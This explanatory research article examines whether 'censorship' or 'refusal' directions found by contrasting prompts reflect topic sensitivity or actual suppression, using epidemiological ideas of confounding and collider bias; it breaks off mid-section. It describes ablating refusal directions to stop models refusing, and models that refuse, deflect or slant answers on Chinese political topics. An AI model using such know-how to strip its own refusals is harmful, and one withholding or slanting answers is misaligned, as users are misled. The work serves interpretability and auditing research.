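# Telling topic sensitivity from suppression in directions found by contrasting prompts

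## What a censorship direction is and why its meaning is in doubt

A censorship direction is a vector that researchers extract from a language model's internal computations, hoping to find what makes the model withhold an answer. Suppose a chatbot from a Chinese developer describes the main types of tea when asked, but declines to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the army crushed student-led protests in Beijing. The chatbot converts each question into a list of several thousand numbers before it starts to reply. Subtracting the numbers for the tea question from those for the Tiananmen question gives a vector that points from the ordinary question to the forbidden one. Researchers do this with lists averaged over dozens or hundreds of prompts. They name the result after the behaviour they were looking for, so it is called a censorship direction or, in work on dangerous requests,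 a refusal direction.

The subtraction alone does not justify calling the vector a censorship direction, because the question the model refuses also concerns politics, killing and a subject that people still argue about. Any of these differences between the two questions can affect the vector, so it may represent the withholding of an answer, the sensitivity of the subject, or a mix of the two.

Chinese-developed models are the main test case because outsiders know a good deal about which topics are off limits. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules in force since August 2023 that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between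 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five from elsewhere refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it:

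$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the token's activation entering layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the attention step adds using earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ is what a small network adds by processing each token separately. Researchers usually read the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question and is about to start its answer.

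The contrastive direction at a layer is a difference of means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} x(p)$$

$S$ is the set of sensitive prompts, $C$ is the set of comparison prompts, and $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual prompts, such as a name or a turn of phrase. It keeps whatever the prompts in $S$ have in common and the prompts in $C$ lack, whether or not the researcher intended it.

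A linear probe approaches the same contrast as a classification problem. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trains his probes by ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum:

$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Each row of $X$ is the activation for one training prompt, $y$ holds the labels (1 for politically sensitive, 0 for control), $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights in $w$ from growing too large. The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product of its activation and $w$. If it sorts prompts correctly, the activations differ in some way between the two groups, but we can't tell from the probe's accuracy what that difference represents.

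Steering and ablation go beyond reading the activations and change them while the model runs. In the notation of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), with $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one, steering adds a multiple of the direction,

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat{r},$$

and ablation removes the activation's component along it,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

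The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The projection $x \cdot \hat{r}$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Ablation sets this projection to zero.

The procedure became standard through *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which contrasted 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones in each of 13 open chat models. Ablating the resulting direction largely stopped the models refusing, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". That reason suits a vector that carries the idea of danger better than one that carries only refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear" and that "harm" or "danger"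 are possible readings. Researchers still use the procedure. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), for example, applies it to six models to test whether a direction built from generic harmful requests predicts refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) applied the method to political censorship. They built a "refusal–compliance" vector, weighting each prompt by how strongly the model tends to refuse or comply. They then examined small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means the models were trained to imitate that larger Chinese model. These are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, the models left the working blank 60 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 5 per cent on other prompts, including harmful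 ones. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and computed a separate vector for it.

Later that year García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, contrasted 579 prompts on sensitive Chinese politics with 562 general questions about China, and used such vectors to remove political refusals from a much larger Qwen model. Frank later computed one vector from sensitive and control prompts, but called it sometimes the political-sensitivity direction and sometimes the censorship direction, which are different claims about what it represents.

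### What counts as suppression

Suppression means withholding or distorting an answer that the model could give. The most useful division is between hard and soft censorship, from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025). Under hard censorship, the model refuses outright or returns something off-topic. Under soft censorship, it answers but leaves out notable elements, making the account incomplete or slanted. Noels, Bied and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models, in up to six languages, and counted an omission only if most of the other models mentioned the point.

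Hard censorship covers two forms of suppression, refusal and deflection. A model refuses when it apologises and says it cannot discuss the matter. It deflects when it changes the subject. In an example from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 responds to a question about Tiananmen by offering to chat about coding and logic problems. Slanted answers are a form of soft censorship. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

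The borders between refusal, propaganda and evasion are not sharp. Two people who independently coded 128 Chinese-language answers for Frank agreed perfectly on which were refusals and well on which were propaganda, but their agreement on evasion was only fair, with a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. García-Ferrero and colleagues use the term "refusal" more broadly, to include state-aligned narratives, deflection and omission.

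Some refusals come from separate filters rather than from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records cases in which DeepSeek's online service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Noels and colleagues attribute such errors, and canned replies that recur word for word, to filters around the model. A direction in the model's activations cannot explain a separate filter's output, so the search for a censorship direction concerns the refusals and slants that the model itself generates.

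False answers are harder to classify, because the definition requires that the model *could* have answered. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. They treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, since such answers keep correct information from the user. Noels and colleagues exclude hallucinations because they think a developer is unlikely to steer a model into making things up. A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, so calling the error suppression requires separate evidence that it did. Asking in another language sometimes provides that evidence. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's political prompts accurately and in detail in English, but refused questions on Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

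A single model can refuse, evade and slant its answers. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), three AI judges classified Qwen3-8B's answers to eight prompts on each of 15 political topics. The model refused all eight prompts on Tiananmen and none on Tibet, where half its answers were slanted and half factual. On Xi Jinping and party rule, the judges found two evasions, three slanted answers and two factual ones, and could not agree on the eighth. The samples are tiny and the labels exploratory, but the mixture matters because a direction computed only from refusals may miss the mechanism that produces slant. It may miss more in newer models. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Frank measured a refusal rate of 25 per cent for Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, and zero for two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026. Over the same period, an automated judge's score for pro-government slant rose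 from 4.83 to 5, the top of its scale.

### Two readings of the same direction

A sensitive-topic feature is an internal signal that the prompt concerns a touchy subject, whatever the model then does about it. A suppression feature is an internal signal that leads the model to withhold or distort its answer. Either could be what a contrastive direction has picked up, and they predict different projections:

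| What the model does | Projection if the direction is a sensitive-topic feature | Projection if it is a suppression feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a question on a forbidden topic | High | High |
| Answers a question on a forbidden topic freely | High | Low |
| Gives a slanted answer on a forbidden topic | High | High, if one signal serves every form of suppression |
| Refuses a question nobody would call sensitive | Low | High |
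| Answers an ordinary question | Low | Low |

Researchers usually find a censorship direction by contrasting refused questions on forbidden topics with answered questions on ordinary ones. Topic sensitivity and suppression are both present in the first group and absent from the second, so more data of this kind can't show which one the direction represents. Cases where the model recognises a forbidden topic and answers anyway would help distinguish them.

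Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the political prompts that Frank gave it in English and about 6 per cent of those in Chinese, yet his probes easily distinguished those prompts from the controls. Frank concludes that the model detects political content but that its training never linked that detection to censorship. This is good evidence that the standard procedure finds a direction whether or not the model refuses much. It is weaker evidence that Yi answers freely, because Yi was not among the nine models whose answers Frank had scored for slant, and he left it out of his primary results over problems with data quality. The result also does not settle what the corresponding direction represents in a model that does censor. Part of it presumably reflects the topic, as in Yi, but the rest could still be suppression.

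For harmful requests, researchers have separated the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal. Activations for refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts form two clusters. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these clusters with harmful prompts that a model had accepted and harmless prompts that it had refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed formatting after the instruction. Accepted harmful prompts lay near the refused harmful ones at the end of the instruction, but near the accepted harmless ones at the end of the input. Refused harmless prompts also switched clusters between the two positions. The activations seem to encode harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one.

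The directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along either direction can still make a model refuse, so a refusal produced this way does not show which of the two a researcher has found. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team's written summary, also notes another possible explanation for the clusters at the end of the input. The model may have accepted some harmful prompts because it misjudged them as harmless, in which case the clusters would still reflect how harmful the model judged each prompt to be. The team addresses this with further steering experiments.

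It is unclear how well the result generalizes to other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similarly low cosine, 0.16, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. But refusal depended on harmfulness in two of the four models it tested, on moral content more broadly in a third, and on something indeterminate between them in the fourth. If models differ this much over harm, there is little reason to assume they all handle political topics alike.

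### Confounding, from coffee to prompts

Epidemiologists have terms for this kind of doubt. The exposure is the possible cause they are studying, the outcome is what they measure, and a confounder is a trait that differs between the compared groups and itself affects the outcome. Coffee and lung cancer are a standard example. *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies* pooled 14 studies and found a 28 per cent higher risk of lung cancer with coffee drinking. But coffee drinkers smoke more. Among the British women in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, 26 per cent of those who drank five or more cups a day were current smokers, against 11 per cent of those who drank none. Because smoking causes lung cancer, coffee drinkers would have a higher risk even if coffee had no effect.

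One remedy is to adjust for smoking. The Japanese study *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk* did this and found no significant association between coffee and lung cancer overall. There was still a positive association among heavy smokers, which the investigators suspect was due to residual confounding, because their measure of smoking was too crude to remove all of its effect. Another remedy is to study only people who have never smoked, as the British team did for pancreatic cancer.

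In the search for a censorship direction, the exposure is whether the model has learned to suppress answers on a topic. The outcome is the activation, usually summarised by its projection. Controversy is a confounder, since forbidden topics tend to be controversial, and a controversial question may shift the activation even in a model that suppresses nothing. Rarity in the training text and emotional charge can work the same way. Comparing questions about Tiananmen with questions about tea controls for none of these factors, and topics were not assigned to the forbidden list at random. Pan and Xu drew their questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked Wikipedia pages. These are sensible places to look for censorship, but all of them are full of protest, imprisonment and dispute.

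A mediator, unlike a confounder, is a step on the causal path from exposure to outcome, so controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. If coffee did harm the lungs by raising the level of some substance in the blood, comparing only people with equal levels of that substance would hide the harm. In a language model, recognition of a sensitive topic can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on the question. Frank describes alignment as three stages: the model detects a concept, routes it to a policy such as refusing or slanting, and generates the output. Detection is a confounder to remove when a researcher wants to know which part of an activation belongs to withholding. But if the researcher wants to know how a question about Tiananmen leads to a refusal, detection is a mediator, and holding it constant would hide the process.

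### What an auditor would get wrong

An auditor who mistakes a sensitive-topic feature for a suppression feature will raise false alarms. In Frank's study, probes identified political prompts with 99 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 95 per cent in GLM-4-9B, even on topics absent from the probes' training, so an alarm based on topic recognition would flag both models. But when both models answered the same set of sensitive questions in Chinese, human reviewers found propaganda in 94 per cent of the Qwen model's answers and in none of the GLM model's, 88 per cent of which they judged accurate.

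A sensitivity detector could also miss the return of censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship, and the new model showed none on the company's own fixed benchmark. Rager and colleagues then tested a copy whose weights had been stored at lower precision to save computing costs. That copy refused ten clusters of topics, most of them politically sensitive in China, while the full-precision model refused none of them. Both versions presumably still represent a question about Tiananmen as sensitive. If so, the detector would give nearly the same reading for both and miss a change that any user could see.

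The other error is to miss suppression that exists. Rager and colleagues point out that most audits test only for failures that somebody has anticipated. They checked their search method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model with published safety training data, and found that the model had learned to refuse incomplete requests and questions about its personal preferences as well as dangerous requests. The incomplete requests and preference questions looked neutral as bare terms, and simple templates that asked the model's opinion of each term did not trigger the refusals, which appeared only after the team generated realistic requests. Refusing to name a favourite colour is harmless, but a developer could train a model to avoid an equally bland subject, such as a supplier or a product defect, and a detector of topic sensitivity would have nothing to detect.

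## How other differences between prompts enter the direction

A direction computed by contrasting forbidden questions with ordinary ones includes every feature that differs on average between the two groups. Each feature contributes in proportion to that difference, so a large difference in controversy can outweigh a small difference in suppression.

### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature of the prompt:

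$$x(p) = b + \sum_j z_j(p)\, f_j + e(p)$$

The vector $b$ is common to all prompts. Each $f_j$ is a direction of length one for a feature such as controversy, $z_j(p)$ measures how strongly prompt $p$ has that feature, and $e(p)$ is whatever is peculiar to the prompt. Averaging over the sensitive prompts $S$ and the comparison prompts $C$ and then subtracting removes $b$ and leaves

$$r = \Delta_{\text{sup}}\, f_{\text{sup}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{sup}} \Delta_j f_j + (\bar e_S - \bar e_C)$$

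Here $\Delta_j$ is the average strength of feature $j$ in $S$ minus its average strength in $C$. The researcher wants the suppression term. The sum over the other features is contamination, and the last bracket is sampling noise.

Adding prompts shrinks the noise but not the gaps. If each of the $d$ entries of $e(p)$ varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the noise is $\sigma^2 d\,(1/|S| + 1/|C|)$, so using four times as many prompts in both groups halves its length. Ten thousand questions about protests and ten thousand about tea would give a very precise estimate of a direction that is still mixed.

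*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) shows the same distinction in practice. Random corruption and wrong labels did not systematically change the angle of a steering vector, but mixing in examples of another behaviour tilted it towards the direction for that behaviour. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) list topic, writing style and length as typical contaminants. When they deliberately added a topic skew, one steering method's score fell by nearly half.

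Treating activations as sums is an idealisation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses the simplest case, in which every pair of prompts differs by the same vector and averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives both the additive form and perpendicular feature directions for image models, under conditions that a language model may not meet. If the joint effect of controversy and suppression differs from the sum of their separate effects, $r$ gains extra terms, but the contamination remains.

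### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this kind of contamination omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the risk of a disease, $y$, depends on coffee and on smoking:

$$y = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma Z + u$$

$D$ is 1 for heavy coffee drinkers and 0 for people who drink none, $Z$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and $u$ is everything else that affects the risk. An analyst who ignores smoking and simply compares the two groups will get, on average,

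$$\beta + \gamma\,(\bar Z_1 - \bar Z_0)$$

Among the British women described earlier, smoking was 15 percentage points more common in the first group than in the second, so the comparison would be off by $0.15\gamma$. When comparing prompts, the activation corresponds to the disease, learned suppression to coffee and controversy to smoking, so the error is $\Delta_{\text{con}} f_{\text{con}}$, the controversy term in the decomposition. The error makes a number too large in the coffee case, but because the activation is a vector, it also turns the measured difference towards another feature.

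*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for neural networks with additive effects. A network trained without the omitted variable picks up whatever part of that variable's effect is predictable from the input. The bias vanishes only when no part of the effect is predictable, as when the variable and the input are independent. In the paper's simulations, the error persisted as the training set grew, and it rose with the strength of the confounder. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) give a more general theory and show how to bound the bias from unmeasured variables.

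Interpretability researchers have run into this problem with images. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment with celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. The two directions were nearly the same, and pushing an image generator along the necktie direction also added facial hair. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes an airplane direction that also contains sky. It corrects this by fitting all the concepts in one regression, which adjusts for the other concepts as a health study adjusts for smoking.

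Some correlation between concepts may be harmless. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested methods on concepts known in advance, and found that probes recovered them about equally well until the correlation between a pair reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. When prompts about Tiananmen are contrasted with prompts about tea, the correlation between sensitivity and controversy is close to 1, because every sensitive prompt is controversial and no comparison prompt is.

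### An example with three features

The example below has three perpendicular features (suppression, controversy and rarity) and leaves out noise for now. The gaps between the sensitive prompts and the others are invented. In the uncontrolled contrast, the gap in controversy is much larger than the gap in suppression. In the controlled contrast, the researcher has cut the gaps in controversy and rarity to 0.1, for instance by matching prompts.

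| Feature | Gap, uncontrolled | Cosine with $r$ | Gap, controlled | Cosine with $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Controversy | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Rarity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Each cosine is the feature's gap divided by the length of the whole vector. For suppression in the uncontrolled contrast,

$$\cos(r, f_{\text{sup}}) = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.8^2 + 0.5^2}} = \frac{0.6}{1.96} \approx 0.31$$

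The researcher went looking for suppression and got a vector 72 degrees away from it, and 23 degrees away from controversy.

A detector built on the uncontrolled vector would do badly on the cases that matter, where topic sensitivity and suppression occur separately. The average sensitive prompt projects 1.96 further along the vector than the average comparison prompt. If the model recognised the same topic but answered freely, the suppression part would disappear, but the difference would still be 1.78, or 91 per cent of the original. A bland question whose answer the model suppressed just as strongly would project only 0.18 further than the average comparison prompt.

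Controlling the gaps makes the vector shorter (0.62 against 1.96), so noise changes its direction more. Noise of length 0.5, at right angles to all three features, would lower the controlled cosine from 0.97 to 0.76 but the uncontrolled one only from 0.31 to 0.30. Using four times as many prompts would halve the noise and bring the controlled cosine back up to 0.90, so a study that controls the gaps needs more prompts than one that doesn't.

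Real features may not be perpendicular either. If the cosine between the suppression and controversy directions were 0.3, the uncontrolled vector's cosine with suppression would be 0.54 instead of 0.31, even with the same gap in suppression. A fairly high cosine with a known suppression direction can therefore come from overlap between the features.

### Contaminated directions in practice

The model's own answer can contaminate the direction. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model from Meta that had to label pairs of statements. The right label is "entailment" when "Alice is a friend of Bob" is followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "contradiction" when "Alice is married to Bob" is followed by "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time and identified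 none of the 4,957 contradictions in one test.

Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector by contrasting the activations for successes and failures. According to their appendix, both groups consisted of contradictions, so each success ended in "contradiction" and each failure in "entailment". The vector then includes the difference between the two answer words, which they call the label-outcome confound. But according to one passage in the main text, almost all the successes were entailments and almost all the failures were contradictions. The model would then have answered "entailment" in both groups, so the groups would differ in the type of question and the correct label but not in the answer word. Because the two descriptions conflict, the evidence for a label effect has to come from how the vector changes the model's answers.

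The vector appears to push the model towards answering "contradiction" rather than repair its reasoning. When applied only to contradictions, it led the model to label every one correctly. But when applied to 500 entailment items from rules that the model already handled with 99.6 per cent accuracy, it reduced accuracy to 40.4 per cent, and the model called 298 of the items contradictions. Extracting the vector by principal component analysis instead gave a similar result, with accuracy falling to 44.2 per cent.

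The paper is inconsistent about gentler steering. According to its text, no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but its table shows perfect accuracy on the original test at several strengths below the chosen one. Better evidence for the label explanation comes from where the vector works. Steering only the label token produced the full effect on contradictions, while steering only the written reasoning before it had no effect. On three other reasoning tasks, adding a constant to the favoured label's score gave the same accuracy as the vector.

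A refusal direction has the same weakness if the model opens its refusals with a stock phrase. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports such a phrase, along with contamination from the questions themselves. Kazei built a set of 784 factual questions on science, history, culture and cinema, 488 of them about matters after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. These refusals reflect missing knowledge rather than politics, but the statistical problem is the same. All 147 refused questions concerned events after the cutoff, so contrasting refusals with wrong answers also partly contrasts recent subjects with older ones.

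Kazei computed both a difference of means and a probe direction from the activations just before the first word of the answer. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.46, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. To interpret the directions, Kazei passed each through the model's output stage, which turns an activation into scores for possible next tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the probe were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The difference of means also ranked "as" first, but its high-scoring tokens included words such as "current", "currently" and "present". Kazei concludes that the difference of means had picked up topical and temporal content.

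Comparing refusals only with wrong answers about events after the cutoff should have weakened the temporal part. Instead, the cosine fell to 0.36 and temporal words dominated the token list. Perhaps "after the cutoff" is too coarse a category, and refusals are concentrated among the most recent events. The temporal words may also come from the refusals themselves, which mention how current the model's knowledge is. A list of tokens can't distinguish these explanations, so Kazei's result supports the claim that the difference of means is a mixture more strongly than the claim that the temporal part is all contamination.

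The two methods disagree because a probe accounts for how much each feature varies *within* the groups. If features vary independently, a probe weights each one roughly by $\Delta_j / \sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the feature's variance within a group. In the uncontrolled example above, suppose that controversy has a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group and the other two features have 0.5. The probe's cosine with suppression rises from 0.31 to 0.74, and its cosine with controversy falls from 0.92 to 0.25. But its cosine with rarity, which is also a contaminant, rises from 0.25 to 0.62.

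A probe can be highly accurate even when other differences between the prompts enter its direction. In Kazei's data, always guessing "wrong answer" would have been 73 per cent accurate at telling refusals from wrong answers. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 82 per cent, and the probe reached 89. The wording alone was therefore enough to get more than half of the probe's improvement over guessing.

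Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and trained probes that never saw the concept they were supposed to detect. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object such as cars and horses. For each object they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on further images without the object and kept 50 that it wrongly flagged.
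3. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object.
4. They tested both probes on the original task.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the false-positive probes 74 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which are different objects found in similar scenes. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary car probe responded partly to roads and vegetation.

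This means that a probe can score well on a concept without having learned it. A politics probe that scores 99 per cent, like Frank's, could rely largely on cues that accompany censorship. But it doesn't mean that three-quarters of what an ordinary probe learns is spurious. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose the false positives because the first probe responded to them, so some similarity between the two probes is built in. An image without a horse may also share real horse-like features, such as the shape of a cow. And with only 100 training images and very many dimensions, the probes could separate their training data perfectly, which makes it easy for them to pick up accidental cues.

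### Sensitivity as confounder and mediator

These examples make it tempting to remove everything except suppression. For beards or skies that would be reasonable, but recognised sensitivity is different because it probably lies on the path to censorship:

$$\text{topic} \rightarrow \text{recognised sensitivity} \rightarrow \text{response policy} \rightarrow \text{output}$$

The path runs from the topic through Frank's sequence of detection, routing and output. An activation at the end of the prompt can contain both the recognition and the policy. The topic also affects the activation in other ways, since it may be rare in the training text or emotionally charged, and these effects need not influence the policy.

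A model's recognition that a topic is sensitive is partly a confounder. Public controversy makes a government more likely to forbid a topic, and it also adds many disputes about the topic to the training text, so any model can learn that the topic is sensitive. Yi-1.5-9B recognised political questions but rarely refused them, which suggests that a model can learn that a topic is sensitive without learning to refuse questions about it.

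But sensitivity is also partly a mediator between censorship training and refusal. Training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen may sharpen its recognition of such questions, and the refusal may depend on that recognition. A researcher who removes this part of the signal therefore removes part of the effect of censorship training.

Suppose that, of the controversy gap of 1.8 in the example, 1.0 comes from ordinary training text and 0.8 from censorship training. Rarity comes entirely from the training text. There are then three vectors that someone might reasonably report:

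| What the researcher reports | Suppression | Controversy | Rarity | Cosine with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw difference between the groups | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Everything that censorship training changed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only the part that belongs to the policy | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Researchers have to say which effect they want to measure before choosing what to control for. Studying what a developer's training did to a model requires the total effect, in the middle row, so adjusting for controversy would be wrong. The adjustment is right for an alarm that detects withheld answers, which should respond only to the policy part and not go off when a model recognizes a sensitive topic without suppressing its answer.

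Controlling for sensitivity can also remove all the variation in refusal. If a model refused every question it recognised as sensitive and answered all the others, it would treat equally sensitive prompts the same way, and no adjustment could separate sensitivity from refusal within that model. The researcher would need exceptions to this pattern, an intervention that changes one without the other, or a second model with a different policy.

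### Stating the causal claim

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should make such choices explicit. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want every study to name its estimand, the quantity that would answer its question if one could compute it exactly. In their refusal example, a researcher who finds that activations predict refusal has found an association, and one who finds that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses has found an effect of that intervention. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

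They also point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, in which case the activations would predict refusal without causing it. In political censorship, an obvious candidate is the model's recognition that a topic is sensitive. They also argue that a feature's name describes the feature together with the contrast that produced it. If honest and dishonest texts in a dataset also differ in formality, the data support the names "honesty" and "formality" equally well. By the same argument, a contrast between prompts about Tiananmen and prompts about tea supports "censorship" no better than "controversy".

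*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) similarly argues that researchers should list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the causal claim rather than a rival explanation. It criticises researchers for reporting a validation measure, such as a change in behaviour after an ablation, as if it showed that those conditions hold.

Both teams audited the literature:

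| | Lin and Liu, first audit | Lin and Liu, second audit | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 papers | 30 papers | 50 papers, 186 claims |
| Who coded it | One person | Two people, from abstracts and basic details | Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight |
| Main finding | No paper had a section on identification assumptions; 6 discussed them in part | No such section in any paper | 53.5 per cent of claims had wording stronger than the method supports |
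| Further finding | 5 papers used a validation measure in place of stated assumptions, and 3 did so in part | 19 to 26 papers did so, depending on the coding rule | 47 per cent under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases |

None of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole field. Lin and Liu hand-picked their papers. The lack of dedicated sections is stronger evidence in the first audit, which searched the main text, than in the second, because an abstract would rarely show whether a paper has such a section. The two coders in the second audit also agreed only weakly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

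Joshi and colleagues' result depends on how one reads ordinary words. They counted "encodes" and "represents" as strong causal claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". When seven AI models, including the original annotator, repeated the coding, they agreed moderately on the size of the mismatch (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

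The case for disclosure does not depend on the counts, because the same vector can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain what changes if they fail. For a censorship direction meant to isolate the policy, one assumption would be that the model represents the sensitive and comparison prompts as equally controversial, which is false when the prompts contrast Tiananmen with tea.

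## Sorting prompts by topic or by the model's response

Before subtracting one average from another, a researcher has to decide how to group the prompts. Sorting by topic puts questions about Tiananmen, for example, in one group and questions about tea in the other, regardless of how the model responds. Sorting by response means running the model first, then separating the prompts it refused from those it answered. Researchers may call the result a refusal or censorship direction in both cases, although the two methods are prone to different errors.

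### Cohort and case-control designs

Epidemiologists face the same choice. In a cohort study, they choose people by exposure, such as whether they drink coffee, and see who develops cancer. In a case-control study, they choose people by outcome, with and without cancer, and find out how much coffee each group drank. When researchers sort prompts, the topic corresponds to the exposure and the model's response to the outcome. The activation is measured at a point between the two.

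A researcher who sorts by topic can fix the groups before seeing any responses, so the model's behaviour does not affect them. However, this design has the confounding described earlier, and it groups together prompts that the model treats differently. If the model refuses 40 per cent of the sensitive prompts, the gap in refusal between the groups is at most 0.4, while the gap in controversy may be close to 1.

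If the researcher labels the responses correctly, sorting by response raises the difference in refusal rate between the two groups of prompts to 1. But the refused prompts can still differ from the answered ones in anything that made the model refuse. Similarly, epidemiologists try to draw people without the disease from the same population as the patients, so that they aren't partly comparing two populations.

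Sorting prompts by the model's response can still separate them by topic. Cyberey and Evans sorted by response, but drew their prompts from about 2,200 harmful instructions and 2,200 harmless ones. Before any steering, Meta's Llama 2 7B refused with an average probability of 0.97 on a benchmark of harmful requests and 0.01 on everyday instructions. When harm and refusal coincide this closely, sorting by response gives nearly the same groups as sorting by harm. In their eight models, the correlation between a prompt's projection on the resulting vector and its refusal score ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, but a vector that tracked harmfulness could produce such correlations too.

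Some prompt collections mix the two designs in a way that is easy to miss. Cyberey and Evans used DECCP, a public set of questions on topics sensitive in China, as did García-Ferrero and colleagues. Its compilers kept prompts because Qwen2-7B-Instruct had refused them, so a researcher who uses DECCP to sort by topic is also sorting by how an older Qwen model responded.

### Selecting on a collider

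A collider is a variable that two or more causes affect. Refusal is a collider because a model may refuse a prompt for being political, for being dangerous, or for some other reason. Keeping only the refused prompts makes these causes negatively associated, even if they were unrelated in the full set.

In the invented example below, political content and danger are unrelated, and either is usually enough to make the model refuse.

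| Type of prompt | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Political and dangerous | 100 | 96 |
| Political only | 100 | 80 |
| Dangerous only | 100 | 80 |
| Neither | 100 | 4 |

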